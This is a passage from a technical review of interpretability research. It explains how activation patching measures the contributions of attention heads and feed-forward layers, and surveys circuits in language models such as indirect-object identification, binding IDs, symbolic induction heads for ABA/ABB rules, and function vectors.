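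Some findings should transfer better than others. Retrieval needs attention weights that respond to the prompt largely because of the architecture, and the poor performance of fixed mixing on ordinary text supports this. The gradients plausibly explain why generic continuations are learned early, and the same pattern appears in Pythia. The location of a comparison is less likely to transfer, because it moved between attention and the feed-forward layer when experimenters changed the number of heads or the type of feed-forward layer. It therefore has to be measured separately in each language model.

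## How activation patching measures what a component does

Retraining a large language model with one part frozen or missing would take too much compute, so researchers change its activations while it runs. Activation patching, the usual method, can measure how much an attention head or a feed-forward layer contributes to a particular answer, but the result depends on which prompts the researchers compare, in which direction they patch and what they hold fixed. Some of these choices make the measured contribution of attention larger and that of feed-forward layers smaller, and others do the reverse.

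### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the method in a guide for practitioners. On the ABA/ABB task it works like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest. Here the clean prompt is "x y x, u v" (answer: u) and the corrupted prompt is "y x x, u v" (answer: v).
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
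3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits of u and v.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the attention layer's output at the last position in layer 10, with the saved one. All later layers compute from the altered vector.
5. Measure how far the answer has moved towards u, then repeat with other components, layers and positions.

The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of u minus the logit of v. Normalised recovery expresses the patch's effect as a share of the gap between the two prompts:

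$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Patching the attention layer gives +3, and patching the feed-forward layer gives −1. Then

$$R_{\text{attention}} = \frac{3-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%, \qquad R_{\text{feed-forward}} = \frac{-1-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 17\%$$

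Yang and colleagues and Li and Webb instead use a causal mediation score, which leaves out the division. Let $f(c)[y]$ be the logit of token $y$ on prompt $c$, and $f(c^*)[y]$ the same logit after the patch. If $y$ is the prompt's own answer and $y^*$ is the answer that the patch should produce, the score is

$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big)$$

In the example, this is 3 − (−2) = 5 for attention and 1 for the feed-forward layer. A score of 5 is large if the two prompts are 6 apart and small if they are 30 apart, so scores from different models are hard to compare.

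*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure matters. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the same addition changes the logits by roughly the same amount from any starting point. The change in probability depends much more on the starting point. With two candidate answers, adding 2 to the logit difference can raise the right answer's probability from 50% to 88%, or from 98.2% to 99.8%. Flip rates are coarser still because they count only changes in which answer the model prefers. A component that moves the difference from −2 to −0.1 gets no credit, while one that then moves it from −0.1 to 0.1 gets full credit.

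The logit difference is also flawed, because a patch that merely damages the model can bring the two logits closer together. In the example, a difference of 0 would count as 33% recovery, twice the feed-forward layer's score, even if the patch carried no information about the rule. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately.

### Why the shares need not add up

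The 83% and 17% add up to 100% only by coincidence. When researchers patch attention in a standard transformer, the feed-forward layer above it responds to the new input, and the 83% includes that response. When they patch the feed-forward layer, its saved output already reflects what attention delivered in the clean run. (Pythia models run the two in parallel within each layer, so there the response comes from feed-forward layers further up.)

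Suppose attention adds 4 to the logit difference directly, and the feed-forward layer uses the copied information to add another 2. Patching attention recovers all 6 and patching the feed-forward layer recovers 2, so the two recoveries add up to 133% of the full effect. If later layers contribute only when both signals are present, each patch alone recovers nothing and the total is 0%. If either signal is enough, each patch recovers the full effect and the total is 200%.

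The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary for the answer.

| What later layers need | Clean to corrupted | Corrupted to clean |
|---|---|---|
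| Both A and B | Neither patch restores the answer | Either patch breaks it |
| Either A or B | Either patch restores the answer | Neither patch breaks it |

According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), most methods for finding circuits (the sets of components behind a behaviour) rely on noising, so they miss components when either of two is enough to produce the behaviour. Denoising can miss components when both are needed. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a feed-forward neuron there responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds both components. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the copied "Nobel" has no effect without "Peace". The neuron would then appear to produce the answer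 alone, although it depends on the head to copy "Nobel".

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show exactly how the two directions differ. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the logit difference when the component has activation $m$ and the rest of the model runs on prompt $r$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The gap between the prompts is then

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \underbrace{Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)}_{\text{component alone}} + \underbrace{Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)}_{\text{rest alone}} + \text{INT}$$

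$$\text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)$$

Denoising measures the first term, and noising measures the first term plus the interaction, INT. In the example, suppose that putting the corrupted attention output into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1. Attention alone then accounts for 5, the rest alone for 3, and the interaction for −2. Denoising attributes 83% of the total effect to attention and noising attributes 50%. Both figures are correct, because only noising includes the interaction.

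The interaction is zero if everything after the component is linear, and it is usually small if the two prompts are very similar. When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, GPT-2 Small's heads ranked almost identically in the two directions, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation in GPT-2 Medium was 0.15.

That task is indirect object identification (IOI), which Chen and colleagues also used to test Pythia. The correct answer is the name that occurs only once, and several "name-mover" heads help copy it to the end. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring one of these heads in the corrupted run of GPT-2 Small raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered it by only 0.29. Groups of heads can also interact. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit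 difference by 3.68, but corrupting only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help when the circuit works, but push towards the wrong name when it doesn't work.

### Choosing what to replace

Researchers can replace anything from the whole residual stream at one position to a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, because it shows at which layers and positions the relevant information is present. But attention and feed-forward layers both write to it, so patching it can't show which of them supplied the information. Patching the output of a whole attention or feed-forward layer separates their contributions. Patching single heads is more precise, but can miss computation that several heads share.

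Researchers can also replace only a head's attention weights, which changes the positions it draws from but not what those positions contain. For example, a head that always attends one place back has the same weights in both runs, so patching them has no effect, although patching the head's output may restore the answer.

A patch can affect the answer directly, through what the component adds to the final residual stream, or indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the direct effect by exchanging the component's output only just before the final normalisation. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the effect through later layers. For example, if patching attention moves the logit difference from −2 to +3, but exchanging its output just before the final normalisation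 moves it only to +1, then 3 of the 5 units are direct and the other 2 come from later layers, which may include feed-forward layers.

Path patching limits the intervention to a single path, such as from a feed-forward layer to the keys of a particular head. It can distinguish cases that look the same under ordinary patching. For example, component A might affect the answer only through B, or it might affect the answer directly while B amplifies its signal.

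### How models retrieve information from a prompt

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) illustrate how the choice of patch changes the apparent role of feed-forward layers. They built 15 tasks in which the prompt contains a context and a request, such as a short story about a vet named Christopher in Valencia and a question about the city. They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and kept the 106 model-task pairs with accuracy above 70%.

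Each experiment used two prompts with different contexts and different requests. It copied the residual stream at one layer, at the last position, from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second. The model could then give the first prompt's answer, the second prompt's answer, or the answer to the first prompt's request based on the second prompt's context. This last answer is correct for neither prompt, so the model can't produce it by carrying over a finished answer.

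In Pythia-2.8b, patching before layer 13 had no effect, and patching after layer 27 mostly produced the first prompt's answer. Patching between layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. The last position apparently represents the request by the middle layers and retrieves the answer from the context later. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, the answer to the first prompt's request in the second prompt's context reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to right answers. The exceptions included large models on a simple induction task, perhaps because they process the request and retrieve the answer in the same layers.

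The request vector doesn't depend much on wording. The patch still worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. Patching in a vector from a single trusted prompt also raised Pythia-12b's accuracy from 15.5% to 97.5% on prompts with inserted text that had misled the model.

To find out which components do the retrieval, Variengien and Winsor studied Pythia-2.8b more closely. They took prompts that ask for the season of the story and tried to make the model give the main character's name instead. In one intervention, they patched the residual stream at layer 16, as before. In the other, they changed only the attention weights, setting every head's weights over the story to their values on prompts that ask for the name. They then compared the direct effects of heads and feed-forward layers with those on unpatched prompts that ask for the name, and expressed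 each change relative to the total effect on those prompts.

| What they replaced | Probability of the name | Change in heads' direct effect | Change in feed-forward layers' direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 16 | 0.69 | −11% | +5% |
| Attention weights of all heads | 0.14 | +9% | −26% |

With the attention weights fixed, the heads contributed slightly more to the name than they naturally do, but the feed-forward layers contributed much less and the model rarely gave the name. Attention weights control what the heads fetch from the story, but the feed-forward layers at the last position also receive the request, which in this experiment was still for the season. Fixing the attention weights therefore leaves out the part of the feed-forward layers' effect that depends on the request.

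Variengien and Winsor speculate that the late feed-forward layers detect that a name doesn't fit a question about the season and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that these layers boost names only when the residual stream contains a request for one. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but either way it is good evidence that attending to the right token isn't enough to produce the answer.

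The components involved also vary more between prompts than the averages suggest. Only 18% of the components with a large direct effect were the same from one prompt to another, compared with 83% when the researchers repeated the measurement on the same prompt. One head contributed only when the city was Cusco, and another only when it was Valencia. The division between processing the request and retrieving the answer is clear at the level of layers, but the individual components involved depend on the prompt.

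### Errors that shift credit between attention and feed-forward layers

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. "x y x, u v" and "y x x, u v" have the same layout, so a feed-forward layer that registers the layout has the same output in both runs. Patching that layer changes nothing, even if the model fails without it. Patching can miss attention heads for the same reason. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the IOI prompts with three different names, so that no name occurred twice, one induction head ranked second among all heads under noising. Swapping the two names instead would have left all four induction heads out of the top 26, because one name would still have occurred twice.

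Some studies don't patch feed-forward layers. To save computation, *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors with brackets, searched only for important heads and kept every feed-forward layer in the circuit. This is reasonable for finding heads, but it can't show that feed-forward layers have no part in the task. The same caution applies to the head circuits that researchers have found for abstract rules and other relations defined in the prompt.

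A patching sweep can miss the role of feed-forward layers in preparing a head's inputs, even if it includes those layers. Suppose a feed-forward layer at an earlier position writes a tag that a later head uses as its key. The head's output already reflects that earlier computation, so patching it may recover 100% of the effect. Patching a feed-forward layer at the last position recovers nothing, because the relevant computation happened at the earlier position. To detect the layer's role, researchers have to patch its output at that earlier position, ideally only along the path to the head's keys, and check whether the head's attention shifts.

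### Redundancy and self-repair

Redundancy can hide a component's importance in language models, as it did in Geerts and colleagues' small transformer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating three name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit difference on the IOI task by only 0.28 from an original 2.57. Ablating them together with eight "backup" heads identified in earlier work does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

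Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the rest of the model is intact. They therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. They searched only attention heads, so their results don't show whether feed-forward layers also serve as backups.

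Not all of these heads are dormant, however. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most similar to name movers had nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers weren't working.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair usually reflects opposition that was there all along. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each, they identified one or two feed-forward neurons that carry about half of the verdict, then varied the signal in these neurons gradually. A later neuron or part of a head, $r$, contributes approximately

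$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

to the verdict, where $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the contribution is −1 in the normal run and +1 once the signal is gone. An ablation study would count this as a repair, but the component has followed the same rule throughout.

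Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at other strengths, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. This is fairly strong evidence for standing opposition in that task, although Ahmad and colleagues had selected components whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsehood. The opposition matters for comparing attention with feed-forward layers because many of the components were feed-forward neurons. If such neurons oppose a head, removing the head also removes their opposition, so the experiment understates the head's contribution.

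*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that a model's response also depends on how researchers remove a signal. In Pythia-410M, backup heads contributed more when researchers removed the retrieval heads completely, but not when they cut only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads. Path patching along a single connection can therefore miss compensation that an ordinary ablation would trigger.

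Redundancy can involve whole layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for minimal sets of layers sufficient to recall a fact about an entity. They found an alternative set for 80% of facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 83% in Qwen3 8B. It is unclear whether the models use these alternatives in normal runs, and facts stored in the weights may behave differently from relations given in a prompt. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), however, removed the circuits it had identified for animacy from four models and found no strong, compact replacement, though this doesn't rule out a more diffuse one.

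The most direct remedy is to patch components together as well as separately. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally can't reveal whether its effect would stay the same if another component changed. In the IOI circuit, they changed one head and measured the effect of a later head whose output they held fixed. The later head's effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run, so measurements of single components sometimes still hold when another component changes. The same design would work for an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

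### Activations that never occur naturally

Zero-ablation needs no second prompt, so it seems simpler than patching, but zero is often not a neutral value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. The neutral value is 4, and setting the neuron to 0 moves it far below the value for a false statement. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, $\lambda$ would be −4, outside the natural range of −1 to 1. Later layers then receive an exaggerated signal for "false" instead of no signal.

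Some researchers replace activations with their average over many prompts, which is usually less extreme than setting them to zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an earlier argument that averages can also be far from anything the model normally produces, and that activations from a real second prompt are therefore better.

Patching in real activations can still produce unnatural vectors. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for patches that replace only some coordinates of a vector. For example, suppose the natural vectors are those within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from the first and the second from the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the circle. Partial patches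 can also change the answer through pathways that are inactive in normal runs. Researchers disagree about how common this is, according to the survey of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

Unnatural activations are a particular concern when researchers remove a whole feed-forward layer, as in the copying test on Pythia-70m, because later heads may receive inputs outside their usual range.

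## Attention heads that carry relations in pretrained language models

Researchers studying how pretrained language models compute relations have mostly looked at attention heads. They have found several kinds of heads whose outputs change a model's answer in predictable ways. But the feed-forward layers kept running in almost all of these experiments, so the results don't rule out that they do part of the computation.

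### Repeated names and binding IDs

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the 26 heads that GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of their sentences. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit works roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write the position of the repeated token into the residual stream. Induction heads signal the repetition by a second route.
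2. At the end of the sentence, another group of heads attends to the second "John" and changes the queries of the name-mover heads, so that they attend less to both occurrences of "John".
3. The name-mover heads attend mainly to "Mary", which receives 59% of their attention on average, and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested whether name movers copy names in general by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most likely tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They took the names' vectors from the residual stream after the first feed-forward layer, so the test includes any changes that layer made to the vectors.

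Wang and colleagues otherwise left the feed-forward layers alone. In preliminary tests, GPT-2 Small still did the task well when they removed any one feed-forward layer other than the first, but it could not do the task when they removed all eleven later layers together. Removing that many layers is too large a change to show what they contribute. When Wang and colleagues measured how one head affects another, they also let signals pass through the feed-forward layers between the two heads, so part of an effect they attribute to a head may come from those layers.

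When a prompt describes several entities, the model must keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model gives an entity and its attribute a shared label, or binding ID. If a prompt places Alice in Paris and Bob in Rome, the vectors for "Alice" and "Paris" would both contain label 0, and those for "Bob" and "Rome" would both contain label 1. To answer a question about Alice, the model would retrieve the attribute with label 0.

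Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the activations of the two attributes. A model that retrieved attributes by their position in the prompt would then pair Alice with Rome. The models kept the original pairs, which suggests that the label moves with the activation. Li and Webb's binding task could not separate labels from positions in this way, because its pairs always appeared in the same positions.

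Binding IDs are only part of the explanation. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. The models relied partly on the order in which the pairs appeared, but this signal was reliable only for pairs near the beginning or end of the prompt. It became diffuse in the middle, where two other mechanisms gave sharper signals. A lexical mechanism finds the answer through the token paired with it, and a reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer token itself. The weakness of the order signal doesn't show up in prompts with only two pairs, because they have no middle. The two studies are compatible if a binding ID records something like "first pair", because a vector can keep that record wherever researchers move it.

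The swap shows that the binding information is in the activation, but not whether attention or feed-forward layers put it there.

### The three kinds of heads behind ABA and ABB

Yang and colleagues made the most detailed study of a prompt-defined relation in a large model. In the extended version of the study, they gave Llama-3.1 70B prompts such as "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest" and "ks ^ ixe ^", each on its own line, where the right continuation is "ks". To find out which heads carry the rule and which carry the answer, they used two kinds of prompt pairs:

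| Pair | Original prompt | Donor prompt | Right answers | Answer if the patch works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ks and ks | ixe |
| Token | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks | ks and ixe | ixe |

In the abstract pair, the rule changes from ABA to ABB but the correct answer is "ks" both times, so patching a head that carries only the answer should not change the prediction. Patching a head that carries the rule should make the model apply ABB to "ks ixe" and answer "ixe". In the token pair, the rule is the same and the answer differs, so patching should reveal the heads that carry the answer.

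Yang and colleagues scored all 5,120 heads of the model on these pairs and found three groups:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, mostly in early layers, act at the third token of each complete example. They attend to the first token in ABA and to the second in ABB, which is the token that matches.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third token of each complete example and predict the role, A or B, of the missing token.
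3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, also act at the end of the prompt. They attend to whichever token of the unfinished example has the predicted role, and copy it.

The first two groups of heads attended more to the second example than to the first. Their scores also depended on position, with the rule mattering at the third tokens in the early layers and at the final position in the intermediate layers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the rule in each example and then gathers the results.

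#### What the heads represent

Attention patterns show where a head gets its information, but not what it passes on. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the heads' outputs across prompts in which the same token had different roles and different tokens had the same role. If a head represents roles, its outputs should be similar whenever the role is the same. If it represents tokens, they should be similar whenever the token is the same. The correlations between these predictions and the actual similarities were:

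| Heads | Prediction from roles | Prediction from tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The first two groups mainly represent roles and the third mainly represents tokens. The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads still contain some information about the tokens. But a linear probe trained on one set of tokens identified the role in prompts made of entirely different tokens, with 98.6% accuracy for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. Some part of each output therefore represents the role in the same way for all tokens.

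The values of the symbol abstraction heads also followed roles (0.67) much more than tokens (0.17), which supports the proposal that these heads pass on the match's position within its example. That position depends on where the example started, so the model has to work it out from the separators and line breaks before these heads can use it. Earlier attention layers, earlier feed-forward layers or both could do this, and patching the heads' outputs doesn't show which.

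The name "symbolic induction head" suggests an induction head that works on roles instead of tokens, looking for an earlier position where the preceding role was the same. With only ABA and ABB, Yang and colleagues couldn't distinguish this from the simpler method of looking for the same position in earlier examples, so they tried the longer rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The queries and keys matched the position within the example (0.63 and 0.73) better than the preceding role (0.33 and 0.29). The heads therefore seem to use the simpler method more than induction over roles. They are also mostly different heads from the ordinary induction heads, since the scores for the two functions had a correlation of only 0.11.

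#### Ablation, other models and other tasks

Yang and colleagues then removed each group's heads in order of score, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, or random heads, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

They conclude that all three groups of heads are necessary and sufficient. Here "sufficient" means only that changing the heads' outputs changes the answer as predicted while the rest of the model runs normally. Nobody has shown that the heads could solve the task by themselves. The task also doesn't inherently require attention heads, since Li and Webb's network without attention learned a short version of it.

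The same three groups of heads appeared in eight other models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, all of which were nearly perfect on the task with ten examples. The four GPT-2 models did badly, and they had very few significant symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. This fits the idea that the task depends on these heads, although GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways.

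The stages also appeared when Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 70B two harder tasks, analogies between strings of letters and verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. However, the individual heads involved often differed between tasks. Symbol abstraction heads' scores on ABA/ABB correlated at 0.20 with their scores on letter strings and at 0.08 with their scores on verbal analogies. Within the verbal task, symbolic induction heads' scores for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63. The model seems to follow a similar sequence of steps in each task without having one general set of heads for abstract rules.

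#### Whether feed-forward layers took part

Before scoring single heads, Yang and colleagues patched whole layers, replacing the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward layer together. These patches show at which depth and position the rule matters, but not which component represents it. The finer analysis of ABA/ABB covered only heads, so feed-forward layers may also help at every stage. For example, one could turn the position of a match into a cleaner representation of the role before the symbolic induction heads collect it. Ablating the heads doesn't rule this out, because it also removes information that later feed-forward layers would receive.

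The exception is the letter-string task, for which Yang and colleagues scored the feed-forward layers separately. If "i j k" becomes "i j l" and "b c d" becomes "b c e", then "w x y" should become "w x z". No head can copy z from the prompt, because z isn't there. The feed-forward layers that affected the answer were mainly those after the retrieval heads. Yang and colleagues infer that the heads first retrieve y and the feed-forward layers then turn it into z. This is plausible, but it concerns how the model applies a known relation to a letter, not how it recognises the relation from the examples. The model also learned the order of the alphabet in training.

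### The same heads with one example and with ten

Llama-3.1 70B gets 95% of the prompts right with just two examples, so it is hard to watch the mechanism develop in that model. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Melissa Wessel studied smaller models that need more examples. Gemma 2-2B completes only 17% of ABA prompts correctly with one example, but its accuracy across both rules is 93% with four and 99% with ten. The extra examples could activate new heads or strengthen the signal in the same ones.

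Wessel found that the leading heads stayed mostly the same as the number of examples in the prompt increased. In Gemma, four of the five leading symbolic induction heads were the same with one, two, four and ten examples, as were three of the five leading heads in each of the other groups. Two random sets of five heads would share 0.12 heads on average. The score of Gemma's strongest symbolic induction head rose from 1.40 to 9.02. The rankings in Llama 3.1-8B were similarly stable. The ranking changed more in Qwen 3-4B, where only one symbolic induction head stayed in the top five at every number of examples.

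Wessel calculated these scores only from prompts that the model answered correctly, which excludes most of Gemma's ABA prompts with one example. The scores therefore show that the heads are active when the model succeeds, but they can't explain why Gemma usually fails on these prompts.

#### Patching in the effect of more examples

To test the failures more directly, Wessel patched the outputs of all three groups of heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. Gemma's accuracy rose from 17% to 88% on ABA and from 57% to 93% on ABB. The model reaches 99% on its own, and part of the gap may come from components that work the same way under both rules, which this method of finding heads can miss.

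With no examples, the prompt is just "ks ^ ixe ^", and neither the ABA nor the ABB answer is more correct. Accuracy here is how often the model follows the rule of the donor prompt, which supplies the patched activations. Patching 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads, out of 208 heads in Gemma, raised accuracy from 1% to 56% when the donor's rule was ABA and from 8% to 73% when it was ABB.

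The donor prompts ended with the same two tokens as the prompts that received the patch. The retrieval heads could therefore have delivered the finished answer, so Wessel also patched each group alone. For ABA without examples, the accuracies were:

| Heads patched | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Symbolic induction | 31% | 35.5% | 6.5% |
| Symbolic induction, donor with different tokens | 23% | 38.5% | 1% |
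| Retrieval | 17.5% | 48% | 15.5% |
| Both groups | 56% | 72% | 44% |
| Random other heads | 0.5% | 5% | 0% |

Wessel argues from Gemma's 17.5% that the patch doesn't work simply by injecting the answer. The argument is weaker for Llama, where retrieval heads alone reached 48%. Donors with different tokens are a better test because they can't supply the answer. In Llama they worked as well as donors with the same tokens, so its symbolic induction heads must transfer a rule that doesn't depend on the tokens. In Gemma they had about three quarters of the effect of same-token donors. In Qwen they had about half the effect for ABB, but the figures for ABA are too low to compare.

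In all these experiments, Wessel replaced only the chosen heads' outputs at the chosen positions and let every feed-forward layer run normally. The results show that a few heads can switch the model from one rule to the other, but not that heads do all the computing after the switch.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

A function vector compresses the effect of the examples into a single vector. To make one for the rule $r$, researchers choose a set $H$ of influential heads, average each head's output at the last position over many prompts that follow the rule, and add up the averages:

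$$v_r = \sum_{h \in H} \overline{\mathrm{head}_h}(r)$$

They then add this vector to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt without examples, often after multiplying it by a constant $s$:

$$z \leftarrow z + s\,v_r$$

The vector is an average over prompts with other tokens, so it can't contain the answer to the new prompt. If the model now follows the rule, the vector must encode what the later layers should do with the tokens in the new prompt.

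In Llama-3.1 70B, Yang and colleagues found that heads' contributions to function vectors, measured at the end of the prompt, had a correlation of 0.86 with their symbolic induction scores. When measured at the third token of each example, the contributions had a correlation of 0.47 with symbol abstraction scores and only 0.06 with symbolic induction scores. Apparently, the model first forms a description of the task within each example, and the symbolic induction heads then combine these descriptions at the end of the prompt.

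Wessel tested the connection by intervention. A function vector built from 29 heads and added at layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B had these effects on prompts without examples:

| Intervention | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

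For ABB, the vector replaces the symbolic induction heads completely, and for ABA it replaces them partly. It can't replace the retrieval heads, which still have to find the token with the right role and copy it. Wessel removed the retrieval heads by setting their outputs to zero, which could also have done some general damage. That damage is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because removing the symbolic induction heads in the same way did much less harm.

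At its natural length, the vector raised accuracy on ABA to only 2%. Wessel had to multiply it by 25 to reach 86%, and at 100 times its natural length, accuracy fell to 21.5%. A vector 25 times as long as the heads' usual combined output may push later layers outside their normal range. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the retrieval heads can carry out instructions in this form than that the model normally uses this form.

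#### Abstract in one respect but not in another

A function vector for a rule works on new tokens, but it may not be the model's general concept of the rule. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and causes with their effects. They presented each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

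Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads of four Llama and Qwen models in two ways. The first ranking used activation patching to measure how much each head helps the model when the examples no longer show a consistent relation. The second measured how similar a head's outputs are for the same relation across formats. The top heads in the first ranking form function vectors, and those in the second form what they call concept vectors.

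In the four models, the two lists of top 20 heads had only one, zero, four and one heads in common. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts, while those for different relations in the same format were very similar. Concept vectors grouped by relation instead, although they retained some information about the format.

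The difference affected what the vectors did. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and ended with "salty". Llama-3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. Adding antonym vectors from different formats raised these tokens most:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
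| English open-ended prompts | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| French open-ended prompts | start of a French antonym (+31 points) | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| English multiple-choice prompts | an opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model begin a multiple-choice answer. In effect, it represented the prompt format as well as the antonym relation. Across the experiments, function vectors were stronger when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

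Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, however. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect a relation while the function-vector heads carry it out, or that the concept-vector heads may form a backup the model doesn't normally need. Patching between formats still found the function-vector heads and not the concept-vector heads, which counts against any claim that the most abstract representation drives the answer.

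In their experiments on the heads behind ABA and ABB, Yang et al. and Wessel changed the tokens but kept the same layout, with the same separators and three tokens per example. The rule these heads carry is therefore largely independent of the tokens, but it may still depend on the layout, as suggested by evidence that symbolic induction heads match positions within an example.

Researchers can also find the heads for a function vector without patching. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged each head's attention between different kinds of tokens and used the averages to predict its output. They then chose the heads whose actual outputs differed most from the prediction. Finding the heads this way took only a single forward pass, and the resulting function vectors worked about as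 well as those based on patching. Since this method doesn't use the model's answers, the similar performance suggests that the heads do something specific to the context and aren't merely a product of how patching scores them.

Adler and colleagues also replaced all the attention heads with their averages in three Pythia models at different stages of training. This left the loss unchanged early in training but began to raise it around the time that induction heads form. This order matches Chen and colleagues' finding that models learn fixed associations before they learn to retrieve information from the prompt.

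### Random walks on a grid

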